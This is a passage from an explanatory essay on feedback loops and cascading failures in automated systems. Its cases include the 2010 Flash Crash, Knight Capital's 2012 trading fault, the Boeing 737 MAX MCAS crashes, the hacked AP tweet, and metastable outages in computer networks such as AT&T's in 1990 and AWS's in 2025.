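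According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices on different trading venues had diverged just before the crash, and the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. Madhavan's *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash* (2012) finds that measures of how widely trading was spread across venues help explain the extreme price moves. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. The order of events fits their theory, but a general shortage of buyers could also have caused both the price gaps and the crashes.

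Their account seems to conflict with the official one, in which traders working across markets were active enough to spread the fall from futures to shares. Kirilenko and colleagues also find that a group of traders that probably included many of these firms absorbed most of the gap between what investors sold and what they bought. The accounts are compatible if trading across markets spread the fall at first, then failed when prices moved too fast.

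Researchers have disputed how the fund company's program placed its orders. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that about half of its orders were instructions to sell at once at the best available price.

### The prosecution of Navinder Sarao

In February 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader living in Britain, with fraud and *spoofing* in connection with the crash. Spoofing means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders the trader intends to cancel. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), he initially faced 22 counts with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years. He fought extradition for a year and lost.

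In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. He admitted placing large orders on one side of the E-mini market to give other traders a false impression of interest (Greenberg Traurig, 2016). In January 2020 the judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a London jail and a year of home confinement. Prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had helped them identify other market cheats.

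Sarao's guilty plea established that he deceived traders in the market where the crash began, but not that he caused the crash. Because he pleaded guilty, prosecutors never had to prove that link at a trial. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* examines it using data on every order in the market, timed to the millisecond, including orders that never led to a trade. It finds the government's allegation about his role highly unlikely, but warns that any claim about the cause needs heavy qualification.

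The 9 per cent rule is a further reason for doubt, because an order that a trader cancels before anyone accepts it adds nothing to trading volume. False orders therefore could not directly have sped up the fund company's program. They could still have discouraged buyers who were watching the waiting orders, which would have made every real sale more damaging.

### Short crashes after 2010

On 15 October 2014, four years after the Flash Crash, a sudden "flash rally" hit the market for US government bonds, one of the most heavily traded in the world. American officials published a joint staff report on it the following year. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such events may now be a normal feature of automated markets.

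Sterling had a flash crash on 7 October 2016. Bellia and colleagues quote the BIS, which regarded the crash as one more in a series of flash events rather than something new. The BIS noted that such events were occurring in a broader range of fast electronic markets than before, including markets whose size and liquidity had once given some protection.

Even briefer price moves seem to be common. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson and colleagues, 2012) counts 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds, or 12 to 15 per trading day across all the shares studied. The paper argues that markets change abruptly in character at timescales below about 0.65 seconds for crashes and 0.95 seconds for spikes. People cannot respond that quickly, so only machines interact.

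The count shows that many price moves are over before a person could intervene, but it doesn't show that a feedback loop causes them. One large order can use up several levels of bids in a few milliseconds without any other program reacting. To find a loop, researchers would need to know which orders triggered which others. Bellia and colleagues similarly complain that people routinely blame automated trading for flash crashes on evidence that is anecdotal at best.

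In *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr compare ultrafast events in American shares across different years and find that liquidity plays a dominant role in causing them. The events follow a similar pattern from year to year, but prices recover at different rates, which they attribute to changes in market sentiment. Their explanation does not rule out feedback between programs, since scarce bids also raise the gain of any loop that works through prices.

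### Measuring how often trades set off trades

Some researchers have tried to measure feedback in ordinary trading without tracing each order. They use a *Hawkes model*, a statistical model in which every event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use the same kind of model for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The expected rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

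Here μ is the rate of events caused by outside news. The sum runs over all earlier events, and φ describes how much each one still raises the rate after a given delay. Adding up φ over all delays gives the branching ratio, n.

Each outside event leads to n/(1 − n) further events on average, for a total of 1/(1 − n) events including the outside event itself. If outside news causes 0.3 events per second and n is 0.7, the market averages one event per second.

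In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette fitted this model to E-mini data from 1998 to 2010. Their events were 24 million changes in the mid-price, the point halfway between the best bid and the best offer. They used windows of 10 to 30 minutes because overall activity changes over the day. The last column of the table applies the formula 1/(1 − n) to their estimates.

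| Period | Branching ratio n | Events per outside event |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 to mid-2000 | about 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Late 2002 | about 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Late 2006 | about 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 2007 to 2010 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 3.3 to 5 |
| 6 May 2010, 2:45 p.m. | 0.95 | 20 |

The rise coincided with the spread of high-frequency trading. To check that busier markets alone didn't explain it, the researchers kept the number of price changes each day the same but scattered them at random times, and the high values of n disappeared.

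They also compared the Flash Crash with 27 April 2010, when American shares fell by a similar amount after a downgrade of Greek government debt. On that day n stayed within its normal range, as expected if news caused the fall. On 6 May n had already risen above its 95th percentile by 2:30, before the worst of the crash. Filimonov and Sornette suggest that n could provide early warning of crashes. But one reading in twenty is above the 95th percentile by definition, so with a new reading every five minutes, an alarm set at that level would go off about four times on an average day. The comparison also rests on only two days, both chosen in hindsight.

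### Do markets sit at the tipping point?

At n = 1 the formula 1/(1 − n) has no finite value, and trading could sustain itself indefinitely with almost no outside news. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, claimed that the E-mini market had stayed near this point from 1998 to 2011. They let the influence of each event fade much more slowly than Filimonov and Sornette had, and fitted the model to periods of two months instead of minutes. If they were right, high-frequency trading had made reactions faster without increasing the total amount of feedback.

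To explain the earlier results, they generated artificial data in which n was always 1 but reactions became quicker over the years. When they applied Filimonov and Sornette's method to these data, it wrongly estimated that n was below 1 and rising. In the earlier years, many reactions came too late to fall within a 30-minute window, so the method missed them.

Filimonov and Sornette replied with their own artificial data in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*. Their simulated events never set off other events, so the true n was 0, but the event rate switched between busy and quiet periods. A Hawkes model fitted to these data gave n close to 1. When the rate of outside news is held constant in the model, it can fit a busy period only as a long chain of events setting off one another. Real markets have many such changes in rate, especially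 over two months.

Later studies therefore let the rate of outside events vary. *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette, 2019) strongly rejected the claim that the markets it studied were at n = 1. *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates* (Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette, 2021) found that n was usually far below 1 in both the E-mini and the euro–dollar market. Assuming a constant rate made little difference in windows of up to two hours, but could raise the estimate by as much as 0.3 in windows spanning days. That could explain much of the result from two-month periods while leaving the original short-window estimates largely intact. The 2021 paper also found that n tends to be higher when automated trading dominates and there is little news.

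Sornette co-authored all three rejections, so they don't come from independent teams. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024), which applies Hawkes models outside finance, reviews the dispute and also concludes that assuming a constant outside rate pushes estimates towards 1. On the other side, Hardiman and Bouchaud acknowledge in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) that n = 1 follows only if the Hawkes model describes markets exactly, which they doubt. The evidence favours a value below 1. The steep rise since 1998 is less certain, because *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), a review of the field, reports the criticism that the original model biased its estimates by assuming that influence fades quickly.

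This dispute has not overturned the broader idea that markets stay close to instability. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) contrasts two explanations for large price jumps that don't follow from news. In one, a very large investor places a very large order. In the other, traders temporarily form a coalition as they react to one another. The Flash Crash had elements of both, since many programs reacted to the effects of one investor's order and to one another.

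Even a reliable value of n would not measure how close a market is to a crash. Filimonov and Sornette's model ignores the size and direction of changes in the mid-price, so a price that moves up and down by the smallest possible step can have a high n without falling. The reading of 0.95 on 6 May therefore suggests that most price changes were reactions to earlier ones, but it does not explain why the price fell by 5 per cent in less than five minutes. The fall also depended on how many investors wanted to sell and how few bids were left.

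## Machines that act on a missing or false signal

A thermostat with a broken thermometer can overheat a house without a runaway feedback loop. If the reading sticks at 10 °C, the heating never switches off, but the boiler burns no more fuel in the tenth hour than in the first. The loop that should correct the temperature has lost its signal, and no other loop increases the heating over time. People often group such failures with runaways because in both cases a machine keeps doing harm until someone stops it.

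The two kinds of failure grow differently. A machine that does harm at a steady rate r has, after a time t, done a total of

harm = r × t

A steady fault does harm at a constant rate, r, from the first second, so stopping the machine in half the time halves the harm. Harm from a runaway usually starts small but grows exponentially, so stopping it early prevents far more harm. The danger of a steady fault depends on r, which can be very large in a fast machine.

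### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost over $460 million because its software kept trading on orders it had already filled. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how this happened, and Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

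Knight's SMARS program ran on eight servers, splitting customers' orders into smaller ones and sending them to the exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. It also reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the servers when installing the code, and nobody checked the work, so the flag still activated Power Peg on that server.

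Power Peg originally used a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the function when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test Power Peg again. After the move, Power Peg had no count of the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders.

SMARS made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes in response to 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The loss averaged a little over $10 million a minute, though the final amount also depended on the prices Knight got when it closed the positions.

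Knight's trades moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price changed by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. But nothing in the SEC's account suggests that these price changes made SMARS trade faster. The fund company's program in the 2010 Flash Crash, by contrast, sold faster as trading volume rose.

The fault spread once, when Knight's staff tried to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so flagged orders reaching those servers activated Power Peg too. If the servers shared the work equally, up to eight times as many new orders could now go wrong. This increase could not happen again, because all eight servers now had the fault.

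The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board, after a sensor on each gave false readings. The sensor measures the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

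Each aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account of the first crash, a high reading made MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again. A faulty sensor's reading stayed high wherever the nose was pointing, so MCAS never received the signal that should have stopped it.

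Each correction by the pilots could lead to at most one new command, which is a branching ratio of at most 1 in the terms used for cascades. The commands could therefore continue indefinitely without multiplying.

On 29 October 2018 the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. A stall warning began shaking the captain's control column as the aircraft left the runway. MCAS worked only with the wing flaps retracted, so it first activated when the crew retracted them. The crew soon extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS, but they did not know it existed and retracted the flaps less than three minutes later.

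MCAS then activated 21 times in just over five minutes. The captain countered each command and kept the aircraft under control. He then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how often he had corrected the stabiliser. The table shows what followed, starting with the stabiliser at 5.4 units on a scale where 4 is neutral and 0 is fully nose-down.

| Start of command (UTC) | Automatic nose-down movement | First officer's nose-up correction | Position after the automatic movement |
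|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 |

The stabiliser's error built up by simple addition, with 23 seconds of nose-down movement and only 10 seconds of correction. The captain had been able to hold his altitude while he kept the stabiliser above about 5 units, but when it was near 0, the first officer could not stop the descent even by pulling on the column with over 100 pounds (45 kilograms) of force. The formula r × t therefore describes the stabiliser's movement better than the harm, which rose abruptly once the pilots could no longer hold the nose up.

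#### What the pilots could see and do

According to KNKT, the crew could have recovered by fully reversing each movement, by no longer using the electric switches so that MCAS did not reset, or by cutting the power to the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They used the cutout switches after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations, with a third pilot in the cockpit to help. Their captain then left the stall warning and the use of the switches out of the aircraft's log.

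The crew of flight 610 had little information about the fault. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An alert should have appeared when the two sensors disagreed, but the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not chosen. The crew got warnings about airspeed and altitude instead, and the first officer spent several minutes finding and reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed. They needed the checklist for a runaway stabiliser, but a runaway stabiliser normally moves continuously, while MCAS moved it in bursts and stopped whenever the pilots used their switches.

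Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. The captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first command but began correcting the stabiliser only after ten. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations during development and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to undo each movement completely.

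After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and the procedure for stopping it, but Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 still crashed on 10 March 2019. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) shows the left sensor jumping to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right one never read above 15.3 degrees. The first officer called for the cutout switches 35 seconds after MCAS first activated, and the next automatic command had no effect.

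By then the stabiliser was at 2.3 units, well below the take-off setting of 5.6. With the motor disconnected, the pilots could move it only by hand, and the first officer said this was not working. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* notes that the engines stayed at take-off thrust and that opposing the nose-down force became harder and eventually impossible.

The flight recorder shows two brief movements by the electric motor about two and a half minutes after the cutout, so someone had probably switched the motor's power back on. Five seconds after the second movement ended, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. The descent rate exceeded 33,000 feet per minute by the end of the recording, according to the bureau's final *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

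Investigators disagree about how much weight to give the crew's actions. According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian report lists the activation of MCAS as the only probable cause. The American NTSB attributes the false reading to an object, most likely a bird, that hit the sensor and broke off its vane, and stresses that airlines had known about MCAS for four months. The French BEA (2023) accepts the Ethiopian analysis of MCAS but wanted more on how the crew performed before it activated. Better flying in those first minutes might have given the pilots more time, but the software would still have depended on one sensor.

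### The false Associated Press tweet

On 23 April 2013 a false signal came from outside the machines, when hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and announced that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The tweet appeared at 1:07 p.m. in New York. The Dow fell by about 150 points, or 1 per cent, and MIT Technology Review's *More Reasons to Clean Up Tweets* (2013) reports that the loss was reversed within seven minutes. According to KQED, Reuters estimated that the fall briefly took $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500 companies.

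The fall lasted less than four minutes. Dataminr, a company that analyses tweets, warned its clients at 1:11 that the account had probably been hacked, but Carrier Management (2013) reports that prices were already recovering. The AP and the White House denied the story within minutes.

The University at Buffalo (2015), describing a study of the episode, says that nobody knows for sure what caused the crash, although many analysts blamed high-frequency traders whose programs read social media. Scientific American's *Twitter Twaddle and the Psychology of Crying (Screaming) Wolf* cites a Wall Street Journal report that programs scanning the news for trading signals treated the tweet as true. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, asked whether "high-frequency reading" had crashed the market, and noted that the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted a very similar event less than a year earlier.

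The speed of the fall fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Human traders can also read a tweet and sell within a minute or two, and other programs may have sold only because prices were falling. The quick recovery suggests that prices mostly followed belief in the tweet. The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* describes the tweet's effect wearing off as traders began to doubt it. A selling loop may have deepened the fall, but news of an attack on the president is enough to explain a 1 per cent drop.

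Other users retweeted the message 4,000 times in under five minutes. A program that measured the importance of news by counting mentions would have treated these retweets as strong confirmation, though they all repeated a single source. Researchers have since shown the same hoax to AI models.

### Checks, limits and time to diagnose

Comparing the signal with a second, existing source could have revealed all three failures. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to SMARS. The second angle sensor on each aircraft was giving normal readings. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out that the AP's own news wire never carried the story of the explosions.

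The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it. Varma, who considers the untested change of 2005 the biggest failure, objects in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* that code which only receives input from other code would not normally repeat earlier checks, just as a program does not ask for a user's password at every step. This objection holds for input checks, but the 212 orders were valid when they reached SMARS and the excess arose inside it, so only a check on its output could have caught the error.

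A limit on total action works even when every signal is wrong. Knight's unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. MCAS had a limit on the size of each command but none on the number of commands. Boeing originally set the size limit at 0.6 degrees, so it would have taken seven uncorrected commands to move the stabiliser from neutral to fully nose-down. After Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, two were enough. Boeing later changed the software so that MCAS activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column.

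Without such limits, the outcome depended on how quickly people could work out what was wrong. The false tweet was easy to disprove, because reporters were at the White House and the AP knew what it had published. Knight's staff had a harder task, even though their system began sending warnings at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before trading opened. It sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

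When trading opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up but could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account held shares from several sources. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading.

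Disconnecting SMARS after one minute would have limited the loss to roughly $10 million, assuming Knight lost money at the average rate. Knight had survived a loss of nearly that size in October 2011, when one of its trading desks lost $7.5 million by mistakenly quoting prices based on test data. Knight then changed the system involved but did not review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

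Kill switches are useful because they can stop a machine before anyone has diagnosed the fault. The crew on the earlier Lion Air flight stopped MCAS without knowing it existed, because the cutout switches disconnected the stabiliser motor regardless of what was driving it. The Ethiopian crew used the same switches much sooner, but the stabiliser was already far out of position and they could not move it back by hand.

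## Computer networks that stay overloaded after the cause is gone

After a brief overload, a computer network can stay overloaded for hours, even though demand has returned to a level it normally handles. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls this a *metastable failure*. It happens to systems that run close to their capacity. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a broken connection, briefly overloads the system, and the overload creates extra work. This extra work keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has ended, in a feedback loop called a *sustaining effect*.

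The booksellers' prices would have kept rising whatever their starting point. In a system prone to metastable failure, however, only large disturbances grow. Small ones die away, so the loop can go unnoticed for a long time.

### Why one retry halves the safe load

Many programs send a request again if no answer arrives within a set time, called the *timeout*. These retries help when a message gets lost but add work when the other machine is merely slow. In an example from Bronson and colleagues, a web application sends 280 queries a second to a database that can answer 300, and it retries each failed query once.

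If a network fault breaks the connection for ten seconds, every query in that time fails. When the connection returns, the database receives retries as well as new queries, up to 560 a second in total. A queue builds up, and although the database is working at full speed, nearly all its answers arrive after the application has stopped waiting for them. The application retries those queries too, so the load stays at 560 a second.

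Below 150 queries a second, the system cannot get stuck in this way. Even if every query fails once, the total stays under 300. A single retry therefore halves the safe load. If the application can retry each query r times, the limit is

safe load = capacity / (1 + r)

Two retries reduce the safe load to 100 queries a second, and with unlimited retries no load is safe. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version of this result, which also covers loops that reduce a system's capacity instead of adding to its work.

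Staying below the limit means paying for database capacity when half of it is normally idle, and operators often run above the limit instead. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second, with a *cache* (a store of recent answers) that handles nine requests in ten. Together they can serve 3,000 requests a second, but if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. It may then answer too slowly for the cache to refill.

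A system above the safe load can get stuck in overload, but it may also recover. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that handled an average of 10 requests a second. Clients sent 9.5 requests a second, waited 9 seconds for each answer and retried up to three times. The clients then raised their rate to 20 a second for 200 seconds, and the queue was still full 600 seconds after the burst ended. Without retries, a queue of 100 requests would have shrunk by about half a request a second and cleared in about 200 seconds.

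The loop becomes self-sustaining roughly when the queue takes longer to clear than the clients' timeout. At 10 requests a second and a 9-second timeout, that threshold is about 90 waiting requests, though in the researchers' model the system begins to tip at around 65. When they cut the arrival rate to 8 requests a second after the burst, the server recovered quickly. The formula is cautious by comparison, since it guarantees recovery only below 2.5 a second.

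### The internet's congestion collapse of 1986

In October 1986 the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, traced such collapses largely to needless retries. Computers on the internet send data in small packets, and the receiver acknowledges those that arrive. If an acknowledgement is late, the sender assumes the packet is lost and sends it again.

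The standard rule for setting the timeout allowed for too little variation in delays, so it worked only while the network was below about 30 per cent of its capacity. On a busier network, senders repeated packets that were still on their way, which made the delays worse. In one test, a connection without Jacobson's changes wasted 65 per cent of its capacity on repeats and sent some of the data five times.

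Jacobson described the load in each short interval, L(i), as new traffic, N, plus a multiple of the load left from the interval before:

L(i) = N + γ × L(i − 1)

Here γ is the gain of the loop. If γ is below 1, the load settles at N/(1 − γ), the same sum that gave the total fall from forced selling. If γ is above 1, queues grow exponentially until the senders slow down.

Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels changed the senders' software so that senders slow down when the network is congested. Damage in transit rarely destroys packets, so a sender can treat a lost packet as a sign of congestion. Each sender limits how much data it has in transit. The sender cuts this limit by a fixed proportion when a packet is lost, and otherwise raises it in small, constant steps. The increases have to be gentle because a network is easy to overload and slow to recover. Senders also wait longer each time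 they resend the same packet, a practice called *exponential backoff*.

A lost packet now led to less traffic instead of more. If congestion continued, the cuts compounded, so traffic could fall as fast as the queues had been growing. ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* says this solution is still in use. It depends on senders following the rule, and copies of the Slammer worm did not follow it.

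### The AT&T failure of January 1990

On 15 January 1990, about half the calls on AT&T's long-distance network failed (Sims, 1990, *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*). *AT&T Crash Statement* (Kemp, 1990) reproduces the company's official explanation. At about 2:30 p.m., a call-routing computer, or switch, in New York had a minor hardware problem and paused for four to six seconds to correct it. It signalled neighbouring switches to send no new calls during the pause.

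When the switch recovered, it began sending out calls again, which signalled to its neighbours that it was back. Each neighbour updated its records, and a software error left it vulnerable for several seconds. If two call messages arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other during that time, they damaged data in the processor that linked the neighbour to the signalling network. The processor shut down to reset itself and a backup took over, but a second pair of messages could disable the backup too. When the neighbour recovered, its own messages could cause the same failure in the switches around it.

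All 114 switches had the same error. Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, said the error came with new software loaded in mid-December (Neumann 1990, *Cause of AT&T network failure*). AT&T intended the update to let switches reach a backup signalling network faster if the main one had problems. Burke (1995), in *All Circuits are Busy Now*, blames a single misplaced instruction, which made the program skip a step when a second message arrived too soon. The network had enough spare switches and routes to survive losing any one of them, but this did not help because every switch had the same flaw.

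The cascade lasted nine hours, although the original fault lasted seconds. For it to continue that long, each recovering switch must have disabled about one other on average, a branching ratio of about 1. The ratio rose with traffic, because more messages meant that two were more likely to arrive close together. Engineers stabilised the network by suspending signalling on the backup links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the vulnerable processors. Burke adds that call volume had also fallen by 11:30 p.m., when the network recovered.

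The trouble started on a public holiday, when there were fewer calls than on a normal Monday, so high demand did not cause it. Callers may have made it worse by redialling. A spokeswoman for Hilton Hotels told Sims that getting through might take ten calls. Sims reports that AT&T normally handled about 80 million calls in an entire business day, so Burke's total of over 50 million blocked calls probably includes many repeat attempts.

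### How reliability features supply the loop

Retries, backups and automatic resets are meant to make a network more reliable. Bronson and colleagues conclude that the root cause of a metastable failure is often a feature meant to improve reliability or efficiency. They regard the feedback loop, rather than the trigger, as the root cause because many different triggers can start the same loop.

Huang and colleagues searched over 600 public incident reports and identified 21 such failures. The outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and the longest, at IBM, lasted just over three days. Engineers' errors, such as faulty settings or undetected bugs, triggered about 45 per cent of the failures, and bursts of traffic played a part in about 35 per cent. Retries sustained more than half of them. In over 55 per cent of cases, engineers reduced the load to help the system recover, for instance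 by rejecting some requests.

The survey shows that metastable failures matter among the worst outages, since they account for at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade. It can't show what share of all computer failures are metastable, because companies mainly publish reports on serious outages, and some reports gave so little detail that the researchers had to use their judgement.

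These loops can form without retries. At the music service Spotify, the software recorded extra diagnostic information about each request that timed out, which slowed the servers further. At Twitter, a test with heavy traffic lengthened the queues in one service. The waiting requests filled its memory, so the software spent more time clearing unused data and less time answering requests, and the queues grew longer. Engineers reduced the load three times, but the service recovered only after they restarted it.

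Such features spread because engineers see their benefits every day but not their dangers. In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives retries as an example. A team that adds more retries will see its daily error rate fall and may conclude that the system has become safer, but the same retries can turn a brief outage into a long one. Brooker thinks that Bronson and colleagues overstate how new their idea is, since engineers in other fields have long studied similar loops, but agrees that fixing only the trigger leaves a system vulnerable to the next trigger.

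### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and software to other companies. In October 2025, a naming fault disrupted its northern Virginia region for more than 14 hours, although engineers fixed the fault in under three hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) explains what happened between the fix and the end of the disruption.

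Programs find DynamoDB, an AWS database service, through the Domain Name System, which translates names into network addresses. For reliability, AWS used three independent copies of the program that kept DynamoDB's addresses up to date. One copy was running unusually slowly and still working from an old list of addresses. A second copy applied the newest list, then began deleting much older ones. At that moment the slow copy replaced the newest list with its old one. It had checked earlier that its list was newer than the one in use, but that was no longer true. The second copy then deleted the old list, which left DynamoDB with no address.

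The fault began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. The software could not repair it, but by 2:25 a.m. engineers had restored the addresses by hand. DynamoDB was working normally by 2:40, but EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, was not.

EC2 runs these virtual servers on many physical machines. A management program keeps a *lease* on each machine, which records that the two are in contact, and must check the machine every few minutes to keep the lease active. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the outage. Virtual servers that were already running continued to work, but EC2 could not start new ones on machines without a lease.

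When DynamoDB returned, the management program tried to renew the leases. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", a term engineers used for the internet's troubles in the 1980s. The company had no established procedure for ending it. Engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and began restarting selected management computers at 4:14 a.m. The restarts emptied the queues, and the program had renewed every lease by 5:28, three hours after the naming fault ended.

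New virtual servers then had to wait for their network settings because another program had a large backlog, which it did not clear until 10:36 a.m. Nothing in AWS's account suggests that this backlog fed itself, so this part of the delay may have been an ordinary queue.

The missing settings also disrupted the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. A checking program removes equipment that fails to respond and restores it when it responds again. Some new servers entered service before their network connections worked, so even healthy equipment alternately failed and passed its checks. The constant changes overloaded the checking program, and the resulting delays in its checks triggered an automatic *failover*, a switch away from equipment that seems to have failed. The failover removed working equipment, leaving some customers with too little capacity. Connection errors ended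 after engineers turned the failover off at 9:36 a.m.

AWS has since made plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover, to slow incoming work to the network-settings program when the queue gets long, and to test how the lease manager recovers from a large failure.

### Predicting metastable failures

Testing a large service under every combination of settings would take too long. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues start with a simple mathematical model that can check a combination in seconds. They then test the risky combinations in a more detailed simulation, and finally on real machines.

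In one example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait 5 seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. After a ten-minute burst of 15 requests a second, the server recovers if its queue can hold no more than 35 requests, but stays overloaded if the queue can hold 150. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds to clear, which is within the clients' timeout, whereas a queue of 150 takes 15 seconds. A longer queue lets the server accept more requests during a burst, but here it also makes the server answer them too late.

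A mock service on Amazon's infrastructure also got stuck when the researchers ran the same test on it. The share of requests that were retries was 20 per cent higher than in the simulation, a difference they had not yet explained. They say such predictions have little practical value until engineers confirm them on the actual service. Alvaro and colleagues report that the models can help engineers find and reproduce these failures within hours instead of weeks.

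*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) proves that metastable failure in its model requires a feedback loop. Without one, the effects of any burst must eventually disappear. A loop alone is not enough to cause failure. For example, a server handles three requests per round, and clients start to retry when more than four requests are waiting, with at most three retries per round. The server can clear a burst of eight requests, but after a burst of ten it keeps receiving three retries per round, exactly as many as it can handle. The queue then never empties, even if clients send no new requests.

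*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes these loops as cycles of components that each try to restore normal operation but disrupt one another. It examines an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, where a program was designed to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server regularly sent a signal to show that it was working. After some servers crashed, the others became overloaded and failed to send their signals on time. The program treated them as failed too, put them to sleep and woke replacements.

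Servers went to sleep almost at once but took longer to wake. Meanwhile, the few remaining servers became overloaded and missed their signals too. By the time the replacements woke, too few servers were active, so the replacements also became overloaded. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered. A monitor that checked only for permanently high load could have missed this kind of failure.

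The researchers redesigned the program to wake replacements first and delay each sleep command. The delay must be longer than the time a server takes to wake plus the time the program waits for a missing signal. They proved that the new version always returns to the minimum number of active servers once the crashes stop and the crashed servers recover. The proof did not require knowing why servers were missing their signals.

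The proof assumes that the designers have estimated the waking time correctly and that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. A proof of this kind also covers only the interactions in the model. The 2026 paper describes another incident, in which an air-conditioning failure made a server overheat and a program put it to sleep. The load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. To rule out that loop, the designers would have had to include temperature in their model.

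## Power grids whose safety devices spread the failure

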